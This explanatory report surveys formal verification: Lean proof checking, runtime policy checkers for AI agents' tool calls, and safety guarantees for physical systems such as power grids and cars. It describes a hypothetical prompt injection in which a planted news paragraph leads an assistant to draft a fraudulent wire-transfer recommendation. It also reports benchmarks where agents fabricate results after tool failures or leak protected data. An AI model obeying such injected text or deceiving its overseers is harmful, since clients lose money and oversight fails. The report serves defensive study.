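Some statements are also much too long to check at a glance. A formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, relies on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib, which does not yet have the necessary definitions. The company Axiom Math recently produced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the building blocks of all finite symmetry. To know exactly what Axiom proved, a person would have to read about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-written library. Buzzard had not met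 anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully.

He thinks the best evidence that Axiom's statement is right is that Axiom managed to prove it. This is reasonable evidence that the list isn't missing anything, because if a faulty definition left a finite simple group off the list, the theorem would be false and a proof should be impossible. It is weaker evidence that the list isn't too long. "Every finite simple group is on this list" remains true after someone adds entries that don't belong, and it would be trivially true if the list included every group.

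### How people check the check

When Mathlib already has a trusted statement, the remaining task is to show that a submitted proof really proves it. Reading the submitted file isn't enough, because Lean's syntax is so flexible that someone can redefine the natural numbers, or addition, and then write a line that looks exactly like Fermat's Last Theorem. Reservoir's *Comparator*, the tool's page in Lean's package index, explains how to prevent this:

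1. A person writes a "challenge" file, which contains the theorem with its proof left blank, and lists the permitted axioms.
2. Comparator compiles the challenge and the submitted solution in a sandbox, so that malicious code in the solution can't tamper with the challenge, and exports both.
3. It compares the two statements, together with every definition that they use.
4. It confirms that the proof uses only the permitted axioms.
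5. It runs the exported proof through Lean's kernel and, if the user wants, through the independent checker nanoda.

The third step would catch a redefined addition sign. Anyone who compiles the solution before running comparator loses the guarantee, because the solution may already have altered the challenge.

For the Riemann hypothesis, volunteers wrote a file that isolates Mathlib's statement and imports nothing else. Comparator and a second tool confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched that statement. Comparator has become reliable enough that Reservoir's *Lean Eval*, a benchmark for formal mathematics, counts a problem as solved if and only if comparator accepts the solution.

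Comparator gives a much weaker guarantee when the challenge leaves part of the answer open. Suppose the challenge is to determine whether the Riemann hypothesis is true. The solver has to define an answer, which should be "true" or "false", and prove that the hypothesis is equivalent to it. A solver could define the answer as "the Riemann hypothesis" and prove the equivalence in one step, since every statement is equivalent to itself. Comparator would accept this, so Reservoir recommends that another verifier, possibly a person, look at every such answer.

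Even an ordinary challenge file can contain the wrong theorem. In a discussion among Lean users, Rute (2025) wanted challenge files for many open problems so that everyone would agree on the target, but cautioned that a file could misstate the problem.

Lean's developers responded to the kernel bugs of summer 2026 by adding four more checkers to the standard download. A single command now runs a proof through all of them (de Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). The public site for Lean checkers now has 36, including one written in Haskell and one in x86 assembly (Breitner, 2026, *Riemann con leche*).

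One of the new checkers, con-leche, comes with a proof that it never accepts a false theorem. Claude wrote the checker and the proof under Breitner's supervision. The proof assumes that set theory is consistent, and the official kernel had to check it, so the reasoning is slightly circular. Because the compiler that turns con-leche into a running program could also be faulty, Breitner had AI translate con-leche into Rust, then used a verification tool to prove that the translation, con-ron, follows the same algorithm. A compiler bug would now have to affect both languages in the same way to go unnoticed. The Riemann proof passed con-leche, con-ron, the official kernel and several checkers by outside programmers.

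Adding checkers may become harder as proofs grow. Con-leche can check all 2.5 million lines of Mathlib in about 100 seconds, but one recent Lean project has more than 50 million lines, and de Moura has seen proposals for libraries of over a billion. He writes that the current method of using external checkers does not scale to that size.

### What a checked proof leaves out

Mathematicians want to know why a theorem is true as well as whether it is. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis would probably fail a comprehension audit, in which a team has to explain its own work. Alpöge writes that he guided Claude to the right situation but that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. Novaknown reports that he admits he has little mastery of the theory behind the decisive steps. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has written an outline of the argument, but the computer scientist Scott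 Aaronson expects that it will take years to distil the ideas, according to Torres.

People can use a theorem without understanding its proof. Buzzard concluded from the Fermat project that AI-written formal proofs are now robust enough to build on, and the agents themselves used thousands of theorems by relying only on their statements. But mathematicians learn from a statement only what they may assume. To adapt the method to a different problem, they need to know how the proof works and which parts would still apply. Anthropic therefore doesn't think formal proofs should replace explanations for human readers, although it suggests they may be the only feasible way to keep up with the volume of AI-generated mathematics.

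A checker also cannot show whether a theorem was worth proving. Lean would accept a correct proof of either 2 + 2 = 4 or the Riemann hypothesis, and a program could prove new sums forever. In OpenAI's case, much of this judgement went into choosing the problems. Leech and colleagues report that the company gave its model about 4,000 major open problems, of which it claimed to have solved 372. They add that 90 of the results concern problems on a list, compiled by AI systems, of the 500 most important in mathematics. No proof checker can determine whether those systems ranked the problems well.

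The same judgement matters for the libraries that future proofs will depend on. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) are sympathetic to translating the whole subject into a form that computers can check, but they are deeply concerned by calls to do it as fast as possible. They expect that a poor job would waste resources at best, and would more likely do lasting damage. An awkward definition can still be consistent, so every checker will accept it, and replacing it after thousands of theorems depend on it is a large project.

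## Can an AI agent's actions be checked while it works?

Software and proofs can be checked before anyone uses them. An AI agent that answers customers, shares files and makes payments may take thousands of small actions a day, and some of them, such as sending an email, can't be undone. A proof about a whole program covers every input in advance, but nobody knows how to prove what a large language model will do with every message it might read. The alternative is a runtime check on each action just before it takes effect.

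An AI agent's actions can be checked while it works because its language model can't act on the world directly. The model outputs a tool call, such as an $80 refund on a particular order, and conventional software carries it out. A checker between the two can allow the call, block it, or hold it until a person decides.

### Rules for single actions

Companies have long used access-control languages to define which employees may do what, and they now apply them to agents as well. Cedar, an open-source language from Amazon Web Services (AWS), serves both purposes. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* gives the example of a refund tool that only John may use, for amounts of "$500 or less". Slightly simplified, the rule is:

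```
permit (principal, action == "process_refund", resource)
when   { principal.username == "John" && input.amount < 500 };
```

Every Cedar rule either permits or forbids something. The first line sets out which users, actions and resources the rule covers, and the second adds conditions. Cedar always combines rules in the same way:

```
allowed(r)  ⟺  some "permit" rule matches r  and  no "forbid" rule matches r
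```

An empty set of Cedar rules blocks everything, and no "permit" rule can override a "forbid" rule. *Cedar* (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2024) proves these properties in Lean. Companies run a separate engine written in Rust, which the team compared with the Lean model on many random inputs.

The example contains a small mistake. The stated requirement allows John to refund exactly $500, but the condition is "< 500". The checker enforces the rule as written, so it will block that refund.

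### What a solver can prove about a set of rules

Cedar has no general loops, so it is far less powerful than an ordinary programming language but much easier to analyse. Rice's theorem doesn't apply to a language this restricted, and Cutler and colleagues found a way to translate any set of Cedar rules into formulas that a solver can always decide. In their tests, translating and solving a question took 75 milliseconds on average.

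To compare two versions of a rule set, for example, the solver looks for a request that one version allows and the other blocks. If it finds one, people can look at a concrete case. If none exists, the versions are equivalent for every possible request. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* describes several uses of this analysis:

| Problem | Example | Result of the analysis |
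|---|---|---|
| A rule that never applies | Permit refunds if the customer's tier is Gold and also Platinum | No customer can meet both conditions |
| A rule that always applies | Permit discounts on orders of at least 100 items or fewer than 100 | Every order meets one of the conditions |
| Rules that conflict | Permit refunds below $100 for Gold customers; forbid refunds below $500 for Gold and Platinum customers | The first rule has no effect |
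| An edit with a surprising effect | Discounts used to exclude limited editions, and now exclude them only in orders of more than 200 items | An order for 73 limited-edition items now gets the discount |

The last case is easy to get wrong because the edit adds a condition and so looks stricter. But none of these checks would expose the mistake in John's rule, because a limit of "< 500" is consistent and the solver has no access to the sentence the rule was supposed to express.

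A rule also depends on an accurate description of the tool. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) points out that a tool might start forwarding data to an outside service while its name and inputs stay the same. The old rule would still allow the call, even though nobody approved the forwarding.

### Rules about sequences

Cedar evaluates each request separately. It can limit one transfer to $5,000, but it can't limit ten transfers to $5,000 in total unless another program keeps the running total and supplies it. Many rules for agents, such as "get approval before selling shares", also depend on earlier actions.

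In late July 2026, AWS released Dogwood, an extension of Cedar whose rules can refer to an agent's earlier actions. One rule in AWS's *Temporal policies* permits a sale of shares only if, within the past hour, somebody approved a sale of the same quantity of the same stock.

Such rules are harder to write correctly. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) describes an agent that requests three transfers of $2,000 at almost the same moment, under a cap of $5,000. If the rule adds up completed transfers, the total is still zero when each request arrives, so all three go through. A rule that differs by one word adds up requested transfers instead, so the third request brings the total to $6,000 and the checker blocks it.

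They are also harder to analyse, because Cedar's solver-based tools don't support conditions about the past. Dogwood's history covers only a single session, and whoever sends the request supplies the session's identifier. AWS warns that a new session starts a new count, so a limit on transfers per session doesn't limit the total across sessions.

### How well do rules restrain agents?

Millstone, Akidau and colleagues (2026), in *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary*, tested a checker that uses Cedar. They work at the data company Redpanda, which runs a version of the system in production. The checker can allow, block or hold a call. It can also remove protected records and fields from the data a tool returns, before the agent sees the data.

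The team gave agents based on four language models office tasks in imitations of two business systems, Jira and ServiceNow. All the agents had written instructions about what they must not do, but only some worked behind the checker. A trial counted as a failure if protected data reached the agent or appeared word for word in its answer, or if a forbidden change went through. The team ran 3,621 trials. In the main comparison, the failure rate was 57.6% with instructions alone and 0.2% with the checker.

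Part of this drop follows from the design, since an agent can't receive a field that the checker has removed. The high failure rate without the checker is more informative, because it shows how little written instructions achieved alone.

The agents also fulfilled fewer requests with the checker, 60.9% compared with 79.1% without it. But many of the tasks completed without the checker involved a leak, and the share completed both usefully and safely was about 22 percentage points higher with the checker.

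A few leaks got around the rules, which control the data an agent receives but can't control what it infers. Four answers contained a protected value that the agent had never received but had worked out from other information. In another trial, an agent learned something about hidden records from the number of results left after filtering.

The experiment didn't test how well people judge the requests that a checker holds for their approval. AWS expects people to stop paying attention if they have to approve too many requests.

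### A rule about the meaning of a text

*The Missing Layer* (Kumar and Jha, 2026) describes a hypothetical case in which approval fails. A financial firm has an AI assistant that prepares briefings for clients. It can read client records, market data and a news feed, but the only action it can take is to draft emails, which a manager reviews. The assistant works for four months without trouble. Then an attacker publishes a news story that looks accurate but contains a paragraph telling AI assistants to recommend that the client immediately wire money to a certain account. The assistant includes the recommendation in a draft. The manager, who by now trusts the assistant, sends the email with minor edits, and the client's money is gone before anyone notices.

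A Cedar rule about who may use which tool wouldn't help, because drafting emails is exactly what the assistant is for. Kumar and Jha argue that the firm needed a different rule, which nobody had written: text from the news feed may inform a summary but may not produce a recommendation to act. As a failure specification:

```
∀ sentences s in a draft:  recommends_action(s)  →  news_feed ∉ sources(s)
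```

In words, if a sentence recommends an action, the news feed must not be among its sources. To enforce this, the system has to keep track of three things:

| Information | How to get it | How reliable it is |
|---|---|---|
| Where each text that the assistant read came from | Record which tool returned it | Exact |
| Which of those texts influenced each sentence of the draft | Pass labels from what the model reads to what it writes | Safe but crude, or precise but fallible |
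| Whether the sentence recommends an action | Ask a language model or a person | Fallible |

The second row is difficult because a language model doesn't copy text from one place to another as an ordinary program does. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) explains that the model may paraphrase, summarise or translate an attacker's words. The words may also influence a decision without appearing in the result, for example if an agent runs a certain tool whenever an email mentions "urgent".

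*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) takes the safe approach of giving everything the model writes the labels of everything it has read. This accounts for every influence, but once the assistant has opened the news feed, the rule blocks every recommendation in the draft, including a harmless one from the firm's own analysts. The firm could avoid this by having one copy of the model write the recommendations without ever seeing the news, and another write the summary. However, the summary might still contain a recommendation, so the third row remains. *Sapien* (2026), another language for rules about sequences of tool calls, passes such questions to a language model.

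Kumar and Jha use the example in a broader argument about overseeing agents. They divide oversight into five layers: recording what an agent does, specifying what it may do, enforcing those limits at the boundary, evaluating the results, and escalating problems to people. In their title, they call specification the missing layer because developers lack a common vocabulary, design principles, ways to combine rules, and procedures for changing them.

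Their other examples vary in how easily a machine could check them. An agent that books travel must keep total charges within the user's budget and get the user's confirmation before a large payment. The system already has the numbers it needs to check both rules. An agent that advises doctors on doses must cite an approved source for every recommendation. A program can check that a citation exists, but checking that the source supports the dose takes someone who understands pharmacology. Kumar and Jha are building a prototype called CARMA for agents that load data into company databases, where the rules are unusually precise. They have no measured results yet.

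### Checking answers against the law

When a rule depends on the meaning of a text, one option is to divide the work. A language model extracts facts from the text, and a conventional program applies the rule to them. Zhang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *RvLLM*, used this approach to check language models' answers about the rules of Singapore's railways. One regulation under the Rapid Transit Systems Act forbids chewing gum on railway premises:

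```
InRailway(x) → ¬ChewGum(x)
```

An expert also writes a plain-English description of each term, which a language model uses to determine whether the term applies. In one scenario, Alex chews gum on a crowded train and it flies out onto a stranger's shirt. The model marks both InRailway and ChewGum as true for Alex, which contradicts the rule, so RvLLM reports a violation. The stranger is also on the train, but it is unknown whether they are chewing gum, so RvLLM draws no conclusion about them.

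RvLLM can also catch a model contradicting itself. If a model answers that 15.2 is greater than 15.12, a rule about multiplication implies that 152 is greater than 151.2. RvLLM then prompts the model with this second comparison, and if the model answers that it is false, one of its two answers must be wrong.

A research scientist took three days to encode 31 of the Act's 53 regulations. Zhang and colleagues then tested 13 language models on 304 scenarios, 280 of which contained a violation. Each model also extracted the facts for RvLLM. Using RvLLM raised the share of violations detected for every model, by 16 to 50 percentage points. DeepSeek-V3 went from 78% to 94%, and Gemini 2.0 Flash from 37% to 87%.

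Adding RvLLM could hardly have lowered the detection rate, because a violation counted as detected if either the model or RvLLM reported it. The same rule can also add false alarms, which increased for six of the 13 models. Gemini 2.0 Flash had none on its own, but with RvLLM it wrongly flagged about 17% of the 24 scenarios without a violation. This estimate is rough because the sample is small. But most real situations don't contain a violation. If one in 100 did, 10,000 situations would produce about 87 correct reports and 1,700 false ones.

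### FormalJudge

Zhou, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *FormalJudge*, apply the same division of labour to everything an agent does during a task. The usual way to automate this kind of oversight is to show a record of the agent's actions to another language model and ask for a verdict. Zhou and colleagues argue that such a judge may overlook a constraint, get the arithmetic wrong or fall for a persuasive story. FormalJudge instead works in four steps:

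1. A language model breaks the user's request down into small questions, most of which have a yes-or-no answer.
2. The system answers them from the record. It reads numbers, dates and other structured data directly where it can, and puts the remaining questions to a language model, showing it only the relevant part of the record.
3. The language model writes a specification in Dafny that combines the answers.
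4. Dafny and the solver Z3 determine whether the agent's actions meet the specification.

Suppose a user asks for a trip to Paris on a budget of $800 and adds that after a flight, the hotel stay must start on the day of arrival. The agent books a $450 flight that lands on 16 March and a $300 hotel stay that begins on 15 March. The constraints are:

```
budget:  450 + 300 ≤ 800                    true
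dates:   flying → check-in ≥ arrival
         true   → 15 March ≥ 16 March       false
```

The trip is within budget, but the hotel booking starts a day early, so FormalJudge rejects it. (The formula is slightly weaker than the request, since it would also accept a check-in a day late.)

Zhou and colleagues compared FormalJudge with several language-model judges, all based on Claude Opus 4.5. One simply gave a verdict. Others reasoned step by step, saw examples first, received the record in a tidier format, or wrote and ran a Python script to check the constraints. The judges assessed seven agent models on three benchmarks. These are the averages across the seven:

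| Benchmark | What the judge has to detect | Simple judge | Judge with Python | FormalJudge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-SafetyBench | Unsafe use of tools | 60% | 66% | 76% |
| VitaBench | Violations of the user's constraints | 66% | 70% | 75% |
| Deceivers | Made-up results after a tool fails | 65% | 75% | 94% |

In a separate test on Deceivers, a judge model with 7 billion parameters used FormalJudge to detect deception by agents ten times its size with over 90% accuracy. The accuracy of ordinary judges fell from 78–85% on the smallest agents to 62–71% on the largest.

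FormalJudge's feedback also helped agents correct themselves. After three rounds, Claude Opus 4.5's safety score on Agent-SafetyBench rose from 70.7% to 99.8%. With the best feedback from ordinary judges, it reached about 85%. A small Qwen model improved too, but only from 31% to 49%.

FormalJudge did best for every agent on every benchmark, so its advantage is probably real, but formal verification may contribute little to it. By the time Dafny runs, the facts are fixed, and the program only has to check whether one logical expression is true. Proofs are useful mainly because they cover every input, and here there is only one. A short Python function with the same facts and expression would give the same verdict. The judge with Python did worse, but it had to write its own script without first breaking the task into small questions. A fairer comparison would give another judge FormalJudge's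 facts but no solver. Zhou and colleagues describe a baseline that extracts facts and then reasons without a solver, but their main results don't include it.

Another likely cause of the large gain on Deceivers is that one of FormalJudge's rules for the benchmark nearly matches the definition behind its labels. Under this rule, an agent is deceptive if a tool failed and the agent gave a substantial answer anyway without disclosing the problem. The simple judge, by contrast, only had to choose between "honest" and "deceptive". On the other benchmarks, many of the labels came from a vote among three language models, so they may contain errors that such models share.

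### When one fact is wrong

Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that most of FormalJudge's remaining mistakes come from the language model, which may misinterpret the user's request or extract a fact incorrectly. The solver can't correct either kind of mistake.

One of their cases shows how much can depend on a single fact. A user asks an agent to send a customer list to an outside marketing agency. The list contains names, email addresses and phone numbers, and the agent sends it without first warning the user or asking for confirmation. The rule is:

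```
violation:  personal_data ∧ external ∧ ¬(warned ∧ confirmed)
```

FormalJudge got the facts right and reported a violation, but only after the file had gone. Now suppose the company applies the same rule before any file leaves. Suppose also that the file is long and starts with several pages of order numbers, and that the language model sees only the beginning. (In their Deceivers experiment, Zhou and colleagues limited file contents to 1,500 characters.) The model concludes that the file contains no personal data:

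| Fact | Correct value | Extracted value |
|---|---|---|
| personal_data | true | **false** |
| external | true | true |
| warned | false | false |
| confirmed | false | false |
| **violation** | **true, so block** | **false, so allow** |

The solver applied the rule correctly, since sending a file with no personal data would not break it. The error was in the facts the language model extracted from the file. Given the same facts, a second solver or a formally verified one would also approve the action, and the customers' details would still go to the agency. The check therefore depends on the language model extracting the facts correctly.

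Small error rates add up when a rule depends on several facts. The deception rule depends on three, and it detects a deceptive agent only if the model gets all three right. If the model gets each fact right 98% of the time and its errors are independent, the rule detects about 94% of deceptive agents.

In one experiment, RvLLM's ability to detect errors depended heavily on which model extracted the facts. Zhang and colleagues tested RvLLM on 23 wrong solutions to mathematical inequalities, all written by the same small model. It detected 52% of them when DeepSeek-V3 extracted the facts and 22% when a weaker model did, using the same rules.

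Even a simple Cedar rule can depend on information from a language model. In an example from AWS, a rule forbids refunds more than 90 days after the order date. The refund amount and the order date both come from the agent's request. If the agent gets the amount wrong, the rule still works, because the tool pays out the same amount that the checker evaluated. But if the agent gives last week's date for an order from last year, the checker allows a refund that it should have blocked. Looking up the date in the order database would prevent this. AWS similarly takes a customer's discount tier from a signed login token that the agent can't change.

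Developers also have to decide what a checker should do when a fact is unknown. In the railway test, RvLLM drew no conclusion from a rule unless it could establish every fact the rule's condition required, so some violations could go unreported. *Agent-Sentry* (2026), which records where each part of a tool call came from, more cautiously treats an unknown source as hostile. This blocks more legitimate work, but a missing fact can't lead to an approval.

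The company could label files that contain personal data, such as the customer list, when it creates them. The checker could then read the label, without needing a language model to interpret the file. If a file has no label, the checker could hold the transfer and ask an employee whether the file contains personal data. That question is narrower than whether to approve the agent's action, and an employee can answer it by reading the whole file, without trusting the agent. The checker could not apply the news-feed rule this way, because no database records whether a newly written sentence recommends an action.

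## Can specifications cover the physical world?

To apply a refund rule, a checker can look up every fact it needs in a database. If an AI agent asks to disconnect a power line, however, the checker has to predict what the rest of the grid will do. Suppose two lines together carry 90 megawatts to a town, and the world model gives each of them a limit of 100. If the agent disconnects one line, the other has to carry all 90. But a line's real limit falls on a hot, windless day, because the air cools it less. Suppose that today it is 80:

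```
in the model:  90 ≤ 100    true, so the checker allows the action
in reality:    90 ≤ 80     false, so the line overloads
```

The checker applied the rule correctly to a wrong description of the grid. A proof about an aircraft or a drug has the same weakness, because it holds only for the world model it uses.

*TwinGridShield* (Rafy, 2026) measured the effect of such errors on a simulated network with five generators and 20 lines. The checker calculates how power would flow after each proposed action and blocks the action if it would break a limit. When the model matched the simulated network exactly, the checker blocked every unsafe action, as expected, because the same calculation had determined which actions were unsafe. When every line's real limit was 20% below the modelled one, the checker approved 30% of the unsafe actions. When the real demand at each point differed from the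 measured demand by up to 20%, it approved 5.6%. The line limits and proposed actions were artificial, so these percentages don't apply to a real grid, but they show that a checker with no errors in its logic can still approve many unsafe actions.

### From model error to real risk

A guarantee about a physical system is often an upper bound on the probability of failure. To find out how much protection it gives in reality, one needs a measure of how far the model's probabilities are from the real ones. The usual measure is the total variation distance:

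```
TV(real, model) = the largest value of |P_real(A) − P_model(A)| over all events A
```

In words, it is the biggest disagreement between the model and reality about the probability of any event. Failure is one such event, so if the proof shows that its probability in the model is at most ε, and the total variation distance is at most δ, then:

```
P_real(failure)  ≤  P_model(failure) + δ  ≤  ε + δ
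```

Suppose the proof limits the risk to one in a million, and the model's probabilities are within one percentage point of the real ones. The real risk is then at most 0.000001 + 0.01, or about 1%. A better proof hardly changes this, while a better model changes it a lot:

| Bound in the model (ε) | Model error (δ) | Bound on the real risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 1% | 1.0001% |
| 1 in a billion | 1% | 1.0000001% |
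| 1 in a million | 0.1% | 0.1001% |
| 1 in a million | 1 in a million | 0.0002% |

The real risk may be far below the bound, because the model's errors may involve events unrelated to failure. But it can also be close to the bound. If a sensor freezes on one day in 100, the model leaves this out, and the controller always fails when it happens, then the risk on any given day is about 1%.

Errors also accumulate over time, so a guarantee becomes weaker as the period it covers gets longer. If the model's predictions for each hour are off by at most 0.01%, the total error is at most 0.24% after a day, 6.9% after 30 days and 58% after a year.

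Engineers can't easily show that δ is small by watching the system. To be 95% confident that an event happens on fewer than one day in 100, they need about 300 days without it. For one day in a million, they need about three million days, or 8,200 years. If they could watch for that long, they could measure the failure rate directly and wouldn't need the proof. In practice, they have to test the parts of the model separately, for example by measuring how hot a line gets under a known load.

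### Leaving room for error

Engineers can also avoid estimating exact probabilities by using a model that allows for more outcomes than will actually occur. Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* gives the example of a model that places a temperature below 50 degrees without predicting its value. If that bound is accurate, a proof that covers every temperature below 50 will hold whatever the exact temperature is.

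In Rafy's experiment, a checker set to 80% of each line's stated limit would have made no mistakes when the real limits were 20% lower than stated. But on days when the real limits matched the stated ones, it would have blocked some safe actions.

If the real world stays within the range the model allows, the risk is at most ε. If it leaves that range with probability δ, the bound is again ε + δ, but δ is now the probability that a stated assumption, such as "the temperature is below 50", fails. Engineers can measure whether it has failed.

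This method fails when the range has to be very wide. Suppose a model of traffic lets every other car do anything physically possible. One of them could always swerve into the car under test, so no controller can pass, even one that keeps the car parked. Engineers then have to assume that other drivers mostly behave reasonably, or estimate how often they don't, and either can be wrong.

### Chips

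Chip design is the easiest physical domain, and proofs are routine for some components. A circuit that divides two 64-bit numbers has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible pairs of inputs. Testing them all at a billion pairs a second would take about 10²² years, but engineers have proved such a divider correct for every pair in seven and a half hours of computing. The specification is also easy to find, because a published standard defines the correct result of every division.

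Whole chips are harder to verify because each additional bit of memory doubles the number of states a circuit can be in. A block with only 300 bits has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible states. Engineers therefore prove properties of selected parts and test the complete design with random simulation.

The world model for a chip is unusually accurate because manufacturers build the hardware to fit it. The voltage in a real transistor varies continuously, but the model contains only zeros and ones. Designers choose voltages and clock speeds that leave a wide gap between a zero and a one, so the simplification almost always holds. It can still fail if a chip overheats, has a manufacturing defect or is hit by a stray particle.

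The same approach works wherever people can shape the surroundings to suit the model. A train on a closed track is much easier to model than a car because it can move only forwards or backwards. People cannot redesign the weather or the human body in this way.

### Aircraft and cars

Some of the best evidence from vehicles concerns their software. HACMS, a programme at the US defence research agency DARPA, put formally verified components, including the seL4 kernel, on real vehicles and had experts attack them. Ammann reports that the components withstood sustained attack, including on a manned helicopter. This is a demanding test of whether attackers can take over the software, but it is little evidence of whether the helicopter will stay in the air, which also depends on its engine, the wind and the pilot.

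Verifying how a vehicle moves requires a model of its dynamics and, if an AI system is driving, perhaps of a neural network as well. A design called the black-box simplex architecture avoids modeling the network by pairing the advanced controller, which nobody needs to understand, with a simple backup controller. The checker only makes sure that the backup could still bring the vehicle to safety, so it doesn't have to prove that the advanced controller will always be safe.

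Suppose an AI system drives a car at 20 metres per second towards a stationary obstacle. The backup controller brakes at 5 metres per second squared, so it needs 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 metres to stop. The checker looks two steps ahead, and each step lasts a tenth of a second, in which the car travels two metres:

| Distance to the obstacle | Distance after two more steps | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 45 m | 41 m | The AI system keeps driving |
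| 43 m | 39 m, too short to stop | The backup takes over after the next step, at 41 m |

The car stops one metre before the obstacle. The checker only has to predict the AI system's driving for 0.2 seconds, however complicated the neural network is. Even short guarantees are useful, because the checker renews them at every step.

The result still depends on the brakes. If the road is wet and the car slows at only 4 metres per second squared, it needs 50 metres to stop and hits the obstacle at about 30 kilometres an hour. To be safe, the checker could assume 3 metres per second squared, which makes the stopping distance 67 metres. The car would then keep a much larger gap than it needs on most days.

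Cars also have to recognise the obstacle. There is no formal definition of what a pedestrian looks like to a camera, so engineers write the specification in terms of distance. For example, a moving car must never come within a metre of any object. This rule is precise, but the checker still relies on the camera to detect the object, much as the rule about customer data relied on a language model to detect the phone numbers.

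### When the model turns out to be wrong

A runtime monitor compares what happens with what the model predicted. If the two differ by more than the model allows, the system switches to a more cautious mode. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* illustrates this with Google DeepMind's table-tennis robot, which learned to play in simulation. The soft rubber on the bat was hard to model, so the developers represented it with three extra springs. This model was good enough for the robot to beat most people, though nobody has proved a limit on the model's error. A monitor could detect when the ball bounces differently than predicted and hand over to a backup controller.

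The monitor reduces the risk by catching some of the cases in which an assumption fails. Let δ be the probability that this happens, m the share of these cases that the monitor misses, and b the probability that the backup fails when it takes over:

```
real risk  ≤  ε + δ × (m + (1 − m) × b)
```

If δ is 1%, the monitor misses one case in 10 and the backup fails one time in 20, the risk is at most about 0.145%, compared with 1% without a monitor. These numbers are invented, but the formula shows that the backup needs as much attention as the monitor.

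On the wet road, a monitor that measures how well the brakes work would detect the problem only after the car started braking, when 41 metres is too short. The backup would fail too, because it relies on the same assumption. A more useful monitor would detect the slippery surface earlier, perhaps from small wheel slips, and lower the braking strength that the checker assumes. In general, the monitor has to detect the error while there is still time to act, and the backup must not depend on whatever has failed.

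Some systems have no safe state to return to. A car can stop at the side of the road, but an aircraft has to keep flying until it can land, and a power grid has to balance supply and demand every second.

### Electricity grids

Power grids are attractive for this approach because operators already have explicit failure specifications, which engineers agreed on long before anyone proposed letting AI agents run a grid. *Assured autonomy* (2025) lists them: supply must equal demand, flows must stay within thermal and voltage limits, and the system must remain stable after a credible fault.

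Better control could also save money. AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Prevent Blackouts* puts the annual cost of balancing Britain's grid at more than £3 billion. Operators don't know in detail how close they are to a blackout, so they keep fossil-fuel plants ready even when renewable power is available. A controller with a trustworthy guarantee could run the grid closer to its limits. However, the spare capacity also protects against errors in the controller's world model, so the controller can do without it only if that model is better than the operators' current understanding of the grid.

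Balancing the grid was a leading example for ARIA's Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that began in mid-2024 and is due to end in 2027. Under the original plan, mathematicians and software developers would create languages and tools for world models, specifications and proofs. A second group would train AI systems to use the tools, and a third would apply the results to real problems.

ARIA planned to finish with a demonstration in at least one narrow domain, in which an AI system would be both more robust and better at the job than existing operations. Full deployment had to be worth billions of pounds. The call for the third group, which was to have about ten teams, said success would depend on showing "that the gatekeeper actually works in a safety-critical domain", as ARIA put it. (The gatekeeper is the checker that blocks any output without a valid proof.)

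The programme has since abandoned much of this plan. In November 2025, Dalrymple told ARIA that he would probably have chosen none of the applicants for the main phase of AI training, because he expected general-purpose models to acquire the same abilities anyway. In 2026, Ammann's programme also dropped its planned second call for physical applications, but let the first call's teams finish their projects. The programme had hoped to demonstrate a safer way to deploy powerful AI than an open chat service. That plan rested partly on the hypothesis that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available, which the programme now considers false.

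New funding goes to cybersecurity, where teams build verified software components or try to break them. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists a rolling call for building the components. Dalrymple's idea of a verified firewall fits this plan. Infrastructure such as power grids used to communicate over dedicated wires, but much of it now uses the internet. A firewall could protect these connections without a model of how electricity flows, which would avoid most of the difficulty of modelling a physical system.

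Results on grids themselves are modest so far. SAGEflex, a University of Oxford project, coordinates large numbers of home batteries, heat pumps and electric vehicles. According to the university's *SAGEflex*, companies have not adopted AI for this because it lacks safety guarantees. The project aimed to create test problems, build a platform for training and comparing AI controllers, and extend that platform to support ARIA's gatekeeper, according to PSAL Oxford's *ARIA SAGEflex*.

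One of its main outputs is *GradMAP* (Zhou, Zeng and Morstyn, 2026), a method for training separate controllers that each run a single device using only local information. It trained 1,000 of them on a simulated local electricity network in 15 minutes on one graphics processor. During training, a detailed model of the network calculates how far the controllers' combined actions exceed its voltage limits, and the method adjusts the controllers to reduce the excess. On new data, the controllers had some of the lowest costs and fewest violations among the methods compared.

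This is useful engineering, but a low number of violations in simulation does not prove a limit on them. The project's other listed output uses AI to control the power consumption of data centres when the grid's frequency changes. Neither output is a gatekeeper that checks proofs before an AI system can act on a grid.

ARIA also funded a team that works on drug supply chains. The team interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built mathematical models of their processes and is working with industrial partners on applications. As with the grid project, much of the work was finding out what to model.

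The programme stopped before a full test, so the change of plan isn't evidence that gatekeepers fail on grids. But the original claim still lacks the demonstration that ARIA said its success would depend on. Ammann still lists energy and transport among the later applications and may open another call in 2027.

Even with a good model, size is a problem. To prove that a system is stable, engineers often look for a Lyapunov function, a quantity that keeps falling until the system comes to rest, like the height of a ball rolling to the bottom of a bowl. Here is a very small example:

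```
system:       next value of x = 0.5 × x
function:     V(x) = x²
after a step: V = (0.5 × x)² = 0.25 × x²,  which is less than x² unless x = 0
```

V still falls at every step if the real factor is 0.7 or 0.9 instead of 0.5, so the proof has room for error. It fails only if the factor reaches 1. The hope behind Ammann's programme is that AI systems will find such functions for large systems and that a small checker will then verify them.

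The checking can also be hard. *A New Neural Network Paradigm for Scalable and Generalizable Stability Analysis* (2025) trains neural networks to provide similar functions for power systems. It verifies them rigorously on small systems but relies on tests for medium-sized ones, because the computation needed for formal verification rises steeply with size. It doesn't prove that the functions are valid for the medium-sized systems, but argues from experience that success on enough small and medium-sized systems makes this "almost assured", which may well be true.

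### Biology

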